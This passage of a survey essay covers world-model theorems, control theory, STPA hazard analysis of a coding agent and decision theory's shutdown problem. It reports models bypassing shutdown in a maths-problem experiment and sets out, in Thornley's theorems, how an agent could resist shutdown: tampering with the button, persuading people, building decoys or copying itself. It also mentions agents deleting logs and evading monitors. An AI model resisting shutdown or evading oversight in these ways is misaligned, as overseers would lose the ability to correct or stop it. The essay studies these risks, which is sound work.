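| Wentworth | A memory that matches the probabilities of the system's states | No, if observations can change those probabilities |
| Virgo and colleagues | Beliefs that an observer can consistently attribute | Yes, but the model may be trivial |
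| Ruffini | Information that shortens the description of the world | Barely, because it has so little information to share |
| Richens and colleagues | Probabilities that an observer can work out from the agent's choices | No, because it could not achieve enough goals |
| Harwood and colleagues (who measure information without calling it a full model) | What an observer learns from knowing the best policy | Yes, it is as informative as any other policy |

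A theorem borrowed from another field applies only where its assumptions hold. Before applying the 1970 theorem to the agent that keeps a company's accounts, a researcher would have to argue that the agent sees everything relevant, that one action settles the outcome, and that a good outcome is simply a predictable one. None of these is true. Richens and colleagues' theorem fits better because it covers long tasks, but the researcher would still need evidence that the agent succeeds at a wide range of goals.

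### What a proof checker can certify

Proof-checking software would not have caught the problem with the good regulator theorem, even though such software has become very powerful. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI newsletter, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines long, written in the proof-checking language Lean, and the Lean community certified it the next day after several independent checks (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026), sooner than anyone could have read it.

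A reader only needs to check the statement and the definitions it uses. The hypothesis takes one sentence to state: every zero of the Riemann zeta function, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part ½. Mathematicians have agreed on what these terms mean since the nineteenth century. If the Lean version matches that sentence, the software checks the proof.

Researchers have no such agreement about what "model" or "agent" means. If someone defined "*R* is a model of *S*" in Lean to mean that *R* = *h*(*S*) for some function *h*, Lean would accept a proof of Conant and Ashby's theorem. It would also accept a proof that the regulator with the shut windows is a model of the weather.

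A certified theorem can even be about an agent that cannot exist. Lu and colleagues proved that no imperfect agent of the kind they studied has a single failure rate below 100% for goals of every length. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so if a theorem assumed such an agent, Lean would accept a proof that the agent contains a perfect world model and also a proof that it contains none.

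AI systems that can write proofs in Lean make it much easier to establish that a proof is valid, so reviewers will spend more of their time reading definitions. A system told to prove that capable agents contain models might use whichever definition of "model" makes the proof easiest. A reviewer should therefore settle the definition before asking for the proof.

Lean can also help test definitions. The author can list a few cases on which everyone agrees, such as the doorstop and a chess program that searches through future positions, and prove which of them the definition includes. She can show that her assumptions are possible by constructing one agent that satisfies them. Two people can also translate the same claim into Lean separately and try to prove that their versions are equivalent. If one version covers a case that the other excludes, they have found an ambiguity to discuss. Conant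 and Ashby's definition would have failed the first of these tests on a regulator that never changes what it does.

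## Control engineering: feedback, internal models and hazard analysis

Control engineers have their own theorem about when a regulator must contain a model. It is easier to interpret than the good regulator theorem because, in simple cases, the model is an identifiable part of the controller.

Control engineers design devices that keep a changing system near a target, such as a car's cruise control. The *state* is what one needs to know about the system now to predict what it will do next, such as the car's speed. The *output* is what a sensor measures, such as the speedometer reading. The *target* is the speed the driver chose, and a *disturbance* is an outside influence, such as a hill. The *controller* turns the gap between output and target into an action, such as braking. Each action changes the next measurement, which changes the next action. This loop is called *feedback*.

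A resting point is stable if the system returns to it after a small push. A Lyapunov function is a quantity, like energy, that is lowest at the resting point and falls over time everywhere else, so finding one proves stability without solving the system's equations. Mylius (2025) points out in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that alignment researchers also use "control" to mean limiting the harm an untrusted model can do, which is different from its meaning in control engineering.

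### A controller with a memory

Let *x* be the car's speed above the target, in km/h. A steady downhill slope adds *d* = 2 km/h every second, and the controller adds *u*, so the speed changes at the rate

*x*′ = *u* + *d*.

Suppose the controller brakes in proportion to the error, with *u* = −4*x*. Then *x*′ = −4*x* + 2, which is zero when *x* = 0.5, so the car settles half a kilometre per hour too fast. Some error must remain, because the brakes have to supply −2 to balance the slope and this controller brakes only when there is an error. The squared distance *V* = (*x* − 0.5)² shrinks at the rate *V*′ = −8*V*, so it is a Lyapunov function and the car is stable at the wrong speed.

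Braking ten times as hard reduces the error to 0.05 but not to zero, and it can make the system unstable if the measurements arrive late. With a delay of *τ* seconds, the controller *u* = −*kx* is stable only if *kτ* is less than π/2. The delay must therefore be below about 0.39 seconds when *k* = 4, and below about 0.039 seconds when *k* = 40.

A better solution is to give the controller a memory. Let *z* be the accumulated error, so that *z*′ = *x*, and let

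*u* = −4*x* − 3*z*.

If *x* and *z* both start at zero, the error is *x* = *e*<sup>−*t*</sup> − *e*<sup>−3*t*</sup>, which rises to about 0.38 and then decays to zero. The accumulator settles at 2/3, and −3 × 2/3 = −2 cancels the slope exactly. Engineers call the accumulator an internal model of the disturbance. Like the slope, it stays constant without further input, and its value can be used to calculate how steep the slope is. Adding a fixed −2 to the first controller would also remove the error on this hill, but not on a hill with a different slope.

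The accumulator models only constant disturbances. On a rolling road, with *d* = 2 sin *t*, the speed keeps swinging about 0.45 km/h to either side of the target, only slightly less than the 0.49 km/h without the accumulator. To remove that error, the controller would need a part that oscillates at the same frequency as the disturbance.

### The internal model principle

Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published the general result for linear systems in 1976. Roughly, a controller that completely removes the error caused by a whole class of disturbances, even when the details of the system change slightly, must contain a copy of the process that generates those disturbances. The copy is an accumulator for constant disturbances and an oscillator for sine waves.

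Wonham and others later developed a more abstract version. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, set out its assumptions:

1. The controller has no effect on the environment that produces the disturbances.
2. Wherever the whole system starts, it eventually reaches its target states and stays there.
3. Once the system is on target, the controller runs by itself, without responding to measurements.
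4. On target, each state of the environment goes with exactly one state of the whole system.

The cruise control fits these assumptions fairly well, although it approaches its target without ever quite reaching it. Once *x* is zero, the accumulator stops changing, and a slope of *d* always goes with *z* = *d*/3. Baltieri and his co-authors prove that the first three assumptions are enough to make the controller a model of the whole system (environment, car and controller). A model of the environment alone also requires the fourth, which they find hard to justify. The third often fails too. If gusts keep nudging the car and the driver will accept any speed within 1 km/h of the target, the controller has to keep responding to hold the speed in that range.

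Their definition of a model is weak. Each state of the thing modelled must correspond to a state of the model, and this correspondence must hold as both change. A controller with only one state satisfies this trivially, just as the regulator with the shut windows satisfied Conant and Ashby's definition.

For the Bayesian reading, Baltieri and colleagues run the correspondence backwards. Each state of the controller stands for a belief, as with the heater in Virgo and colleagues' theorem, and the belief is the set of environments that could go with that state. An accumulator at 2/3 stands for the belief that the slope is 2. Baltieri and colleagues prove that these beliefs always change consistently with Bayesian reasoning. But the reasoning is very simple, because observations don't affect it and no environment belongs to more than one belief. The belief states that Shai and colleagues found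 in transformers are much richer, since they change with every symbol the network reads.

So the principle gives little support to the claim that a capable AI agent must model the world. An agent that writes software changes its own environment, seldom eliminates every error, and depends on what it observes from one moment to the next.

### Does alignment need control theory?

In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that formal control theory should be central to alignment research. Perrier objects that researchers mostly report how particular models behaved in particular tests, which guarantees nothing about other conditions. Perrier also objects that they lack a common scheme for saying where in a system a safeguard acts and how it affects other safeguards. The paper proposes a stack of ten layers, from computer hardware through training and behaviour to society. Poor training data in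 one layer, for instance, could undermine a good output filter in the next.

The list of layers could be useful to people who never write down an equation. The complaint about guarantees is harder to act on, because somebody first has to say what the state, the target and the measurable error of a language model are. Perrier answers with a toy model:

*w*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *w*<sub>*t*</sub> − *u*<sub>*t*</sub> + *ξ*<sub>*t*</sub>  
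*y*<sub>*t*</sub> = *c*ᵀ*w*<sub>*t*</sub> + *v*<sub>*t*</sub>

Here *w*<sub>*t*</sub> is the list of the network's weights at step *t* of training, *u*<sub>*t*</sub> is the update the trainer makes, and *y*<sub>*t*</sub> is a safety score, such as a toxicity rating. The list *c* gives each weight's contribution to the score, and *ξ*<sub>*t*</sub> and *v*<sub>*t*</sub> are random noise. The trainer knows *c*, a target score and a set of target weights *w*\*. Standard theory then gives the best way to estimate the weights from the scores (a Kalman filter) and the best update to make.

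**The state.** In the toy model, the weights are hidden and their effect on safety is known. The developer of a real language model can read every weight exactly, but nobody knows how billions of them combine to produce safe or unsafe behaviour, and the effect is certainly not a simple sum. Once the model is in use, its weights stay fixed, and the changes occur in the conversation, the activations and, for an agent, the files it edits.

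Even if we accept its assumptions, the toy model can fail when there is more than one weight. Suppose there are two weights, each with independent noise, and the score depends only on the first. The scores provide no information about the second weight, and the noise makes its estimate steadily worse. Perrier's equation for the filter's long-run uncertainty then has no solution.

The update rule is meant to steer a model's weights towards *w*\*, the weights of an aligned model. (As printed, it steers them towards zero, but that is easy to fix.) Anyone who knew *w*\* could load those weights and would not need a controller. A target score is more realistic. A company can aim for less than 1% toxic replies, but it has no comparable number for whether a model does what its user intends.

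A controller can only be as accurate as its sensor. If the speedometer reads 0.1 km/h too high, the accumulator will bring the reading exactly to the target and leave the car 0.1 km/h too slow. Similarly, a controller that relies on a toxicity classifier will remove only the toxicity that the classifier detects. Perrier discusses a version of this problem, Goodhart's law, which is the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one when people make it a target. Perrier replies that this affects every method that optimises something, and that robust control can prepare for the worst case. This preparation requires a limit on how bad the worst case is. An engineer can find that limit for a speedometer by checking it against a better instrument, but nobody has a better instrument for checking the honesty of a model that may recognise when it is being tested.

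Perrier also responds to the objection that language models are too large and complicated for this kind of mathematics, arguing that engineers developed stochastic control for uncertain systems and that even a rough model may provide useful limits. This argument is reasonable where someone can measure how the system responds, as in the next example.

### Feedback inside a network

In *activation steering*, researchers change a model's behaviour by adding numbers to its activations while it runs. To make a model less toxic, they can feed it toxic and non-toxic text and compare the average activations at each layer. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a control problem. The activations are the state, the non-toxic average is the target, and the difference between the two averages at layer *k* is the error *r*(*k*). Layers take the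 place of time because each layer works on the previous layer's output.

Several popular steering methods add a multiple of *r*(*k*), which makes them proportional controllers. Nguyen and his co-authors prove that such methods leave an error behind whenever a lasting disturbance is present, like the car that settled at 0.5. They therefore add

*u*(*k*) = *K*<sub>*p*</sub>*r*(*k*) + *K*<sub>*i*</sub>[*r*(0) + … + *r*(*k* − 1)] + *K*<sub>*d*</sub>[*r*(*k*) − *r*(*k* − 1)].

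The middle term is the accumulator. The last term responds to how fast the error is changing, which keeps the accumulator from overshooting. They tested the method on two small language models with 1,000 prompts from a dataset that researchers use to provoke toxic replies, and a classifier counted how many of the replies were toxic:

| | Gemma2-2B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.17% | 5.80% |
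| Proportional term only | 0.68% | 1.21% |
| All three terms | 0.51% | 0.72% |

Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only slightly, from 53.1 to 51.3 for Gemma and from 65.3 to 64.5 for Llama. But the proportional term, which people were already using, accounts for 95% of the improvement in Gemma and 90% in Llama. The extra gain from the other two terms is no larger than the margins of error. Control theory explained very well what an existing method was doing and may have improved it a little.

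Some of the assumptions fit a language model poorly. An accumulator cancels a constant disturbance, but nothing ensures that different layers push the activations in the same direction. Nguyen and colleagues also show that the accumulator can cancel only the part of the disturbance that steering can affect. Their theory describes what happens after many layers, but Llama3-8B has only 32. One of their two demonstrations of the theory used a network 150 layers deep with random weights. The feedback also operates only while researchers are calculating what to add. After that, the model gets the same additions in every conversation, whether or not the conversation is becoming toxic.

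*Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a controller that does respond during use, recalculating its correction at every time step. It acts on models that turn camera images and instructions into a robot's movements. The paper includes an accumulator because the model's training pulls steadily against the steering, and a proportional term cannot overcome a steady pull. Strong corrections made the robot worse at its task, so the controller caps them at a fixed limit. Under such a limit, any controller can fail to cancel the pull. If the car's brakes could supply no more than 1, no amount of accumulated error would cancel a slope of 2.

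### Hazard analysis of a coding agent

Engineers can also analyse feedback loops without equations, which lets them include people. The engineer Nancy Leveson regards accidents as failures of control, in which the people and machines that should keep a system within safe limits fail to do so, even if no part has broken. Her method for finding such failures in advance is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA).

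*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies a four-step hazard analysis to an imaginary AI company. The company is based on public documents, and its engineers use an AI agent to write code.

To decide what to prevent, Carlucci et al. first list six losses, including the loss of company secrets and the loss of human control over the codebase. They then list eight hazards, conditions that lead to a loss if circumstances are bad enough. One hazard is that the safeguards do not match what the deployed model can do. Negating a hazard gives a constraint, in this case that the safeguards must always match or exceed the model's abilities.

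**Drawing the control structure.** A safety team oversees the engineers and the agent, the engineers direct the agent, and the agent changes the codebase. Each controller sends commands down and gets feedback from below. Each also has a "process model", its picture of whatever it controls, which may be out of date. For example, the safety team may not know that the engineers switched to a more capable agent last week.

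STPA looks for unsafe commands by assuming that any command can be unsafe in four ways. The table applies these to the safety team's command to stop the agent. The example of a late command comes from the study, and the other three are illustrations.

| What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives the command | The agent deletes its own logs and the team lets it continue |
| Giving it causes harm | The team stops a harmless agent halfway through a database update |
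| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The team stops the agent after it has already produced something dangerous |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The team restarts the agent before anyone has found the cause |

**The analyst asks how each one could happen.** The late command could result from a slow procedure, if the team sees the problem but has to wait for approval, or from slow feedback, if the warning sits in a queue. In either case, the monitor, the team and the off switch work as designed.

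According to the public documents, automated monitoring flags a problem to a human about 30 minutes after an interaction ends, and some agents work for a whole day. If an agent did something harmful one hour into an eight-hour run, and no other safeguard caught it, the warning would arrive about seven and a half hours later. As with the cruise control, the faster the system acts, the less delay it can tolerate. The company could check the agent's work during the run, let one person stop the agent without a meeting, or slow the agent down.

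Carlucci and colleagues also used two related methods. With the first, they looked for gaps in an organisation's plans and found that the published frameworks name someone who can extend a model's deployment before an audit is complete, but nobody who can cut it back. With the second, they looked for ways in which ordinary work can weaken good safeguards. They found, for instance, that upgrading the agent overnight would leave the company with monitors tuned to the old one. The second method assumes that everyone is doing their best, so it could miss an agent that deliberately evades its monitors.

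These findings are specific enough for a company to check, but they are only hypotheses. Carlucci and his co-authors had no access to a real company's operations and did not estimate how likely any scenario was. They expect other analysts would produce a different list.

### Is STPA worth the effort?

According to Mylius, the safety policies in which some AI companies outline how they identify risks mention workshops and discussions with experts but describe no systematic method for finding hazards. Mylius applied STPA to an AI deployment for which another team had already sketched a safety case, and found causes of failure that the sketch had not made explicit. However, the other team had not tried to be exhaustive, so the comparison is only weak evidence that STPA finds more hazards than other methods.

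Companies may object that STPA is slow and depends on the analyst's judgement. Mylius accepts that it is subjective but sees little alternative when there are no past disasters from which to calculate probabilities. The best evidence on the time it takes is a pilot study at Google, in which two engineers working part-time for five months analysed the reliability of a service. If Google had known earlier about the defects they found, it could probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Those incidents had already happened, so hindsight may have helped the engineers. A fairer test would be to give two teams the same new AI system, have only one use STPA, and later compare the problems each team listed with what went wrong.

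### Dobbe's critique

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology thinks the field should have learned from this tradition long ago. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) responds to the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts had just published. He argues that AI safety researchers mistake the reliability of a model for the safety of the system around it, which includes operators, managers and the people it affects. He calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. His argument is roughly that nobody can list a system's hazards without knowing what people will use it for.

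A medical example supports the distinction between reliability and safety. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that helped decide which patients in the United States should get extra care. The model used past spending on a patient as a sign of how ill they were. But Black patients tend to have less spent on them for the same illness, so the model underestimated their needs, and more accurate predictions of spending would not have corrected this.

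Kroll and his co-authors treat alignment and benchmark scores as properties of a component, which they consider necessary but unable to establish that a system is safe. They also describe how business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on a new subsystem of its 737 MAX. Boeing argued to regulators that the subsystem had already worked well in a military tanker, but the MAX version differed in important ways that nobody explained to the pilots, and fatal accidents followed. An AI company would make a similar mistake if it tested a model as a chatbot and then relied on those results when giving the model access to the company's codebase.

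Dobbe concedes that the International AI Safety Report recommends system safety methods, though not in its executive summary. He is right that a company can't establish safety by testing the model alone. The best reply is that some hazards are inside the model, and improving the organisation around it will not remove them. Suppose safety engineers conclude from their analysis that the agent must stop when told to. They can decide who gives the command and make sure it arrives quickly, but whether the model obeys depends on how the developer trained it.

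People who use STPA on AI acknowledge this. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, built a checklist of ways that humans could lose control of an AI system and tried it on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. One entry describes an AI system that follows commands only when they don't conflict with its own goals. The checklist can remind an analyst to consider this possibility, but Barrett and colleagues say that their framework does not try to solve alignment, and that they don't know whether it would work for AI more capable than people. Organisations manage to control clever employees, including some who lie, but an AI system might deceive people much faster and on a much larger scale. If no arrangement could control such a system, an analysis could at most show this before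 anyone builds it.

Kroll and colleagues reject questions about the risks of AI systems that do not exist yet, but Dobbe does not need to go that far. Engineers value STPA largely because they can use it on a design, before there has been an accident to learn from. Barrett and colleagues even include human extinction among the losses an analysis could start from.

Companies need both alignment research and safety engineering. For a coding agent, an alignment researcher could measure how often the model ignores a command to stop, and a safety engineer could work out how long it would take anyone to notice. The company should know both numbers before letting the agent change its code.

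## Analytic philosophy: decision theory and the shutdown problem

A safety engineer can make sure that a stop command reaches a coding agent quickly, but whether the agent tries to block it depends on what the agent prefers and how it chooses. Philosophers studied preference and choice long before anyone trained a neural network. Alignment researchers have proposed a new theory of rational choice, which few academic decision theorists take seriously. Alignment researchers have also started training language models with a philosopher's method for designing agents that don't resist being switched off.

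### What counts as a result in philosophy

Analytic philosophers, who dominate English-speaking philosophy departments, try to make their arguments explicit enough that a critic has to say which premise she rejects. Their results include distinctions between claims that people had confused, counterexamples (cases that a theory gets wrong), and the occasional theorem. One counterexample is to the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, which many philosophers once accepted. Someone who glances at a stopped clock just when it happens to be right has a justified true belief about the time, but most people would say that she doesn't know it. No experiment could show that this judgement is right, and the counterexample persuades only readers who share it.

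In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the decision theorist Wolfgang Schwarz says that journals expect a paper to make a significant point, be clearly written, describe earlier work correctly, and support its main claims with coherent arguments. They don't require it to convince its referees, and Schwarz adds that published papers rarely convince him. An alignment researcher can therefore infer that a philosophy paper in a good journal is competent, but not that its conclusion is true.

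In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith explains why work of this kind is hard to judge. In empirical alignment research, as in ordinary science, people can test an interpretation of one experiment by running another. Conceptual alignment research includes clarifying threats, theorising about agency and criticising plans that nobody can test yet. People can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith thinks humanity has been fairly good at judging ordinary science but poor at judging philosophy, futurism and politics, because disagreements in those subjects last so long. Formal proof helps where it is available, and some conceptual work becomes testable later. For example, researchers discussed AI systems that might deceive their trainers well before any model was capable enough to experiment on.

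### Functional decision theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI set out functional decision theory in 2017, mainly to improve on the standard theories' advice in Newcomb's problem. In this problem, a transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. You can take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put the million in the opaque box only if she predicted that you would take it alone.

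Each theory scores an action *A* by multiplying the value of every possible result by a probability and adding up:

value of *A* = Σ *P*<sub>*A*</sub>(*S*) × *u*(*A*, *S*)

Here *S* is a state of the world, such as the million being in the box, and *u* is how good the result is. The theories differ on *P*<sub>*A*</sub>(*S*).

- **Evidential decision theory** uses the probability of *S* given the news that you do *A*. Taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so you should take one.
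- **Causal decision theory** counts only what your action causes. The predictor has already filled the box, so the chance that it holds the million is the same whatever you do, and taking both always gets you $1,000 more.
- **Functional decision theory** asks how likely *S* would be if the procedure by which you decide had *A* as its output. The predictor worked out what that procedure would do, so if its output were different, her prediction would probably have been different too. You should take one box.

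Functional decision theory doesn't always agree with the evidential theory. If smoking were harmless but an inherited lesion caused both cancer and a liking for cigarettes, smoking would be evidence that you have the lesion, so under the evidential theory you should abstain. Under the causal and functional theories you may smoke, because the lesion isn't a prediction of your decision. If both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and you can see the million, you should take both under the causal and evidential theories, but still only one under functional decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares argued that functional decision theory is better because people who follow it end up with more of what they want.

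### The referee's objections

Schwarz refereed their paper for a philosophy journal. He recommended that they revise it heavily and resubmit, but the editors, who had already seen one round of revisions, rejected it. The 2016 reviews of agent foundations papers were anonymous, whereas Schwarz published his main comments under his own name and answered readers who disagreed.

Schwarz thinks functional decision theory gives terrible advice. Suppose a secret would ruin you, a blackmailer wants a single payment of $1, and you know nothing like this will happen to you again. Under the theory, you should refuse, because blackmailers tend to avoid people whose decision procedure leads them to refuse. Schwarz calls this "insane" but admits he can't prove it from premises Yudkowsky and Soares would accept.

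His objections to the paper itself don't depend on that judgement. If your decision procedure chooses one box, then to evaluate taking both you have to suppose that a mathematical function has an output it doesn't have, which is like supposing that 6,288 + 1,048 is not 7,336. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false assumption of this kind. So if the function's output were "both boxes", the opaque box would be empty, and it would also contain a million dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares listed this as an open problem, but until somebody solves it, the theory yields no definite recommendation. Schwarz suggested supposing instead that you are the kind of agent who takes both boxes, which is at least possible, and he couldn't see why they hadn't done so.

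Schwarz also found that the paper overlooked similar theories by David Gauthier and Justin Fisher. He doubted its claim that a theorem supporting causal decision theory carries over to the new theory, because two of the theorem's first assumptions seem to fail. These problems of novelty and validity should worry a reader who is sure that one should take one box as much as they worried Schwarz.

One reader replied that a perfect predictor would never let a follower of functional decision theory be blackmailed, so the cases in which the theory does badly are impossible. Schwarz answered that he had meant predictors who are reliable but sometimes wrong. The reader said that the bad cases would then be rarer than the good ones. Schwarz agreed that purely selfish agents who follow the theory often do better on average. By the end, they hardly disagreed about the agents' payoffs, but Schwarz doesn't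 think average success shows which choice is rational.

### The bomb

The best-known counterexample comes from the philosopher William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. You must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take it, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who died long ago simulated you, and put the bomb in the left box only if she predicted that you would take the right one. She left a note saying that she had predicted you would take the right box. Her predictions were wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your behaviour again.

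Under both standard theories, you should pay the $100. Under functional decision theory, you should take the left box, because if your procedure chose left, the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and not put a bomb there. Before the prediction is made, a policy of going left has a 10⁻²⁴ chance of killing you and a policy of going right costs $100, so going left is better unless you value your life at more than $10²⁶. But you can see the bomb, so you know that going left will kill you. MacAskill proposes that any decision theory should respect Guaranteed Payoffs, his principle that if you know exactly what each option leads to, you should take the one with the better result.

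Abram Demski, who has worked on related theories, replied that one should judge a choice by the whole process that puts people in front of the boxes. Among a trillion trillion people who would go left, about one burns and the rest pay nothing, whereas people who would go right all pay $100. MacAskill had already objected to this standard in response to an earlier comment from Demski. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but have since tasted both and prefer hummus. MacAskill argued that, judging by your earlier expectations, you should order avocado. Demski pointed out that the best policy all along was to order whichever you turned out to like. Demski is right about the sandwiches, but the bomb is a harder case because the best policy in advance is terrible for the person who reads the note.

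Another commenter noticed that the story doesn't specify what the simulated person saw. If the simulated person saw an empty box on the left, she would have gone left. A real person who sees a bomb there knows she is facing the predictor's one mistake, and she can go right without any conflict between the theories. The counterexample works only if the simulated person also saw a bomb.

MacAskill also argues that most predictors wouldn't need to know your decision procedure. If Scots tended to take one box and the English tended to take both, a predictor could do better than chance by asking where you were from. Under functional decision theory, this would presumably count as a mere correlation, and you should take both boxes. There may also be no fact about whether two machines run the same procedure. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever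 ours shows one. Depending on how one reads the display, it either computes something different or writes the same answers in another notation.

### Advising a person or designing an agent

MacAskill distinguishes a standard for judging actions from a procedure for choosing them. In chess, checkmate decides who wins, but a player does better by following rules of thumb, such as keeping her queen back early on, than by thinking only about checkmate. Causal decision theory is a standard for judging single actions. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly defended functional decision theory by how well its followers do over a lifetime, so MacAskill concludes that it is "not playing the same game". Schwarz similarly describes an engineer who wants to build a successful agent, and he accepts that she might have reason to build one that refuses blackmail.

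The engineer wouldn't necessarily choose functional decision theory. She could instead build an agent that follows causal decision theory but is too proud to pay a blackmailer, and somebody might punish agents for following functional decision theory. MacAskill expects the best procedure to be messier than any of the three theories and to depend on the agent's surroundings and computing power.

The two sides of this debate have seemed to share the word "rational", but one used it about a choice and the other often used it about a design. People still disagree about which question decision theory should answer. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (June 2026) argues that how to program an AI is a different subject, and a reader replied that anyone can win an argument by choosing the definitions. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, published nine days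 later, calls the debate an impasse and tries to end it by treating the two sides as pursuing different projects.

In 2020 a leading philosophy journal, the *Journal of Philosophy*, did publish a paper on functional decision theory, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Soares and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein. Its title refers to a puzzle that decision theorists had discussed since 1978. Death has predicted whether you will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will come for you in the predicted city. If you follow causal decision theory, whichever city you expect to be in, the other one looks safer, so you can't settle on either. If you follow functional decision theory, you reason that Death will probably find you wherever you go, so you may as well stay in Damascus and save the cost of the journey. *Cheating Death in Damascus* therefore starts from a problem its readers already had,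 but it acknowledges that a complete version of the theory would need to explain what would be true if a mathematical function had a different output, and when two algorithms are similar enough to count as one.

### The shutdown problem

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, avoids that confusion by saying at the start which question he is asking. Decision theorists usually study how people choose or how rational agents would. He calls for a third branch, "constructive decision theory", about how we want artificial agents to choose and how to build agents that do. His example is a problem that Soares and colleagues posed in 2015, which is to design a capable agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

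Suppose that people will press the button with probability 50% if the agent leaves it alone. The agent can lower the probability to 10% or raise it to 90%. Thornley's First Theorem assumes six things about the agent:

| Premise | What it means |
|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available |
| Backward Induction | It thinks at least one step ahead and judges actions by what it expects to follow |
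| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | It doesn't care, in itself, whether it has tampered with the button |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | If two prospects are equally good, it doesn't mind how the probability is divided between them |
| Transitivity | If *X* is at least as good as *Y*, and *Y* at least as good as *Z*, then *X* is at least as good as *Z* |
| Better Chances | It prefers *X* to *Y* exactly when it would rather have a higher chance of *X* and a lower chance of *Y* |

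An agent that meets all six conditions and prefers to keep running will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed. Because it doesn't care whether it tampers with the button, it values staying on the same however that comes about, and the same is true of shutting down. Looking one step ahead, it sees that its three actions give it a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of staying on, and it prefers the 90% chance. By the same reasoning, an agent that prefers to shut down will try to get someone to press the button.

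This suggests building an agent with no preference either way. The Second Theorem shows why that is difficult if the agent also satisfies Completeness, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Suppose an agent can discover zero to five facts in either a short run or a long run. To be useful, it has to prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it is indifferent between five facts in a short run and five in a long one, it must prefer five in a long run to four in a short one. Of the 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, it can lack a preference in at most six. In the other 30, it has a reason to tamper with the button.

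Tampering might take time or energy, which could deter the agent. The Third Theorem relates how much the agent would give up to tamper to how patient it is. It keeps the assumptions of Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness, and adds that the agent cares only about what it achieves at each step and when it is switched off. Suppose the agent would give up discovering 50 facts now to discover 101 at the next step, and doesn't mind an extra step in which it discovers nothing. Then it would also give up the 50 facts to stop someone from switching it off before that next step. A more patient agent, which is usually a more useful one, would give up more.

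Thornley uses the theorems as a checklist for designers. To be sure that an agent won't tamper with the button, designers have to be sure that it violates at least one premise. They could train it to dislike tampering, but they might only teach it to avoid the methods they thought of. It could still talk people out of pressing the button, build a decoy, or make a copy of itself that ignores the signal. The dislike might also be too weak to stop the agent from taking an unusually good opportunity.

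### Do the premises describe real AI systems?

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) disputes the same premise for a different reason. Thorstad's dog would like to eat something disgusting it found on a walk, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent that cares about people's wishes might prefer to keep running and still prefer not to resist once someone has asked it to stop. Such an agent cares whether it tampered with the button, and would take an urgent request as evidence that carrying on could be disastrous. Thorstad concludes that the theorem gives little support to fears of an existential catastrophe unless someone shows that AI systems will be badly confused about people's wishes or largely indifferent to them.

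He is right that the theorem alone doesn't show that future systems will resist. But designers need grounds for confidence that an agent will behave like his dog, not just the possibility that it will. Thornley's worries about training apply as much to training an agent to care about people's wishes as to training it to dislike tampering.

The experiment that Thorstad examines most closely tested thirteen models on a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, bypassed the shutdown and kept working in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to comply cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction lowered its rate to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three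 models by explaining exactly how to shut down. So clear instructions worked well on models from 2025 that had little at stake. We can't infer from the experiment how a more capable system with a strong goal of its own would behave.

### Preferences only between runs of equal length

Thornley's own solution gives up Completeness. An agent has a *preferential gap* between two options if it considers neither at least as good as the other. Suppose an agent has no preference between 5 units of work in a short run and 7 units in a long one. If it were indifferent, raising the 5 to 6 would make it prefer the short run. An agent with a gap still has no preference between 6 units in the short run and 7 in the long one, although it prefers 6 to 5 when both runs are short. People have gaps too. Someone torn between becoming a doctor and a musician usually stays torn if the orchestra offers her another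 £100 a year.

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is everything that happens in one run, up to shutdown. A POST agent wants to do well in a run of any given length but has no preference between any two runs of different lengths. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent will be *neutral*, which roughly means that it never gives anything up to make one length more likely than another.

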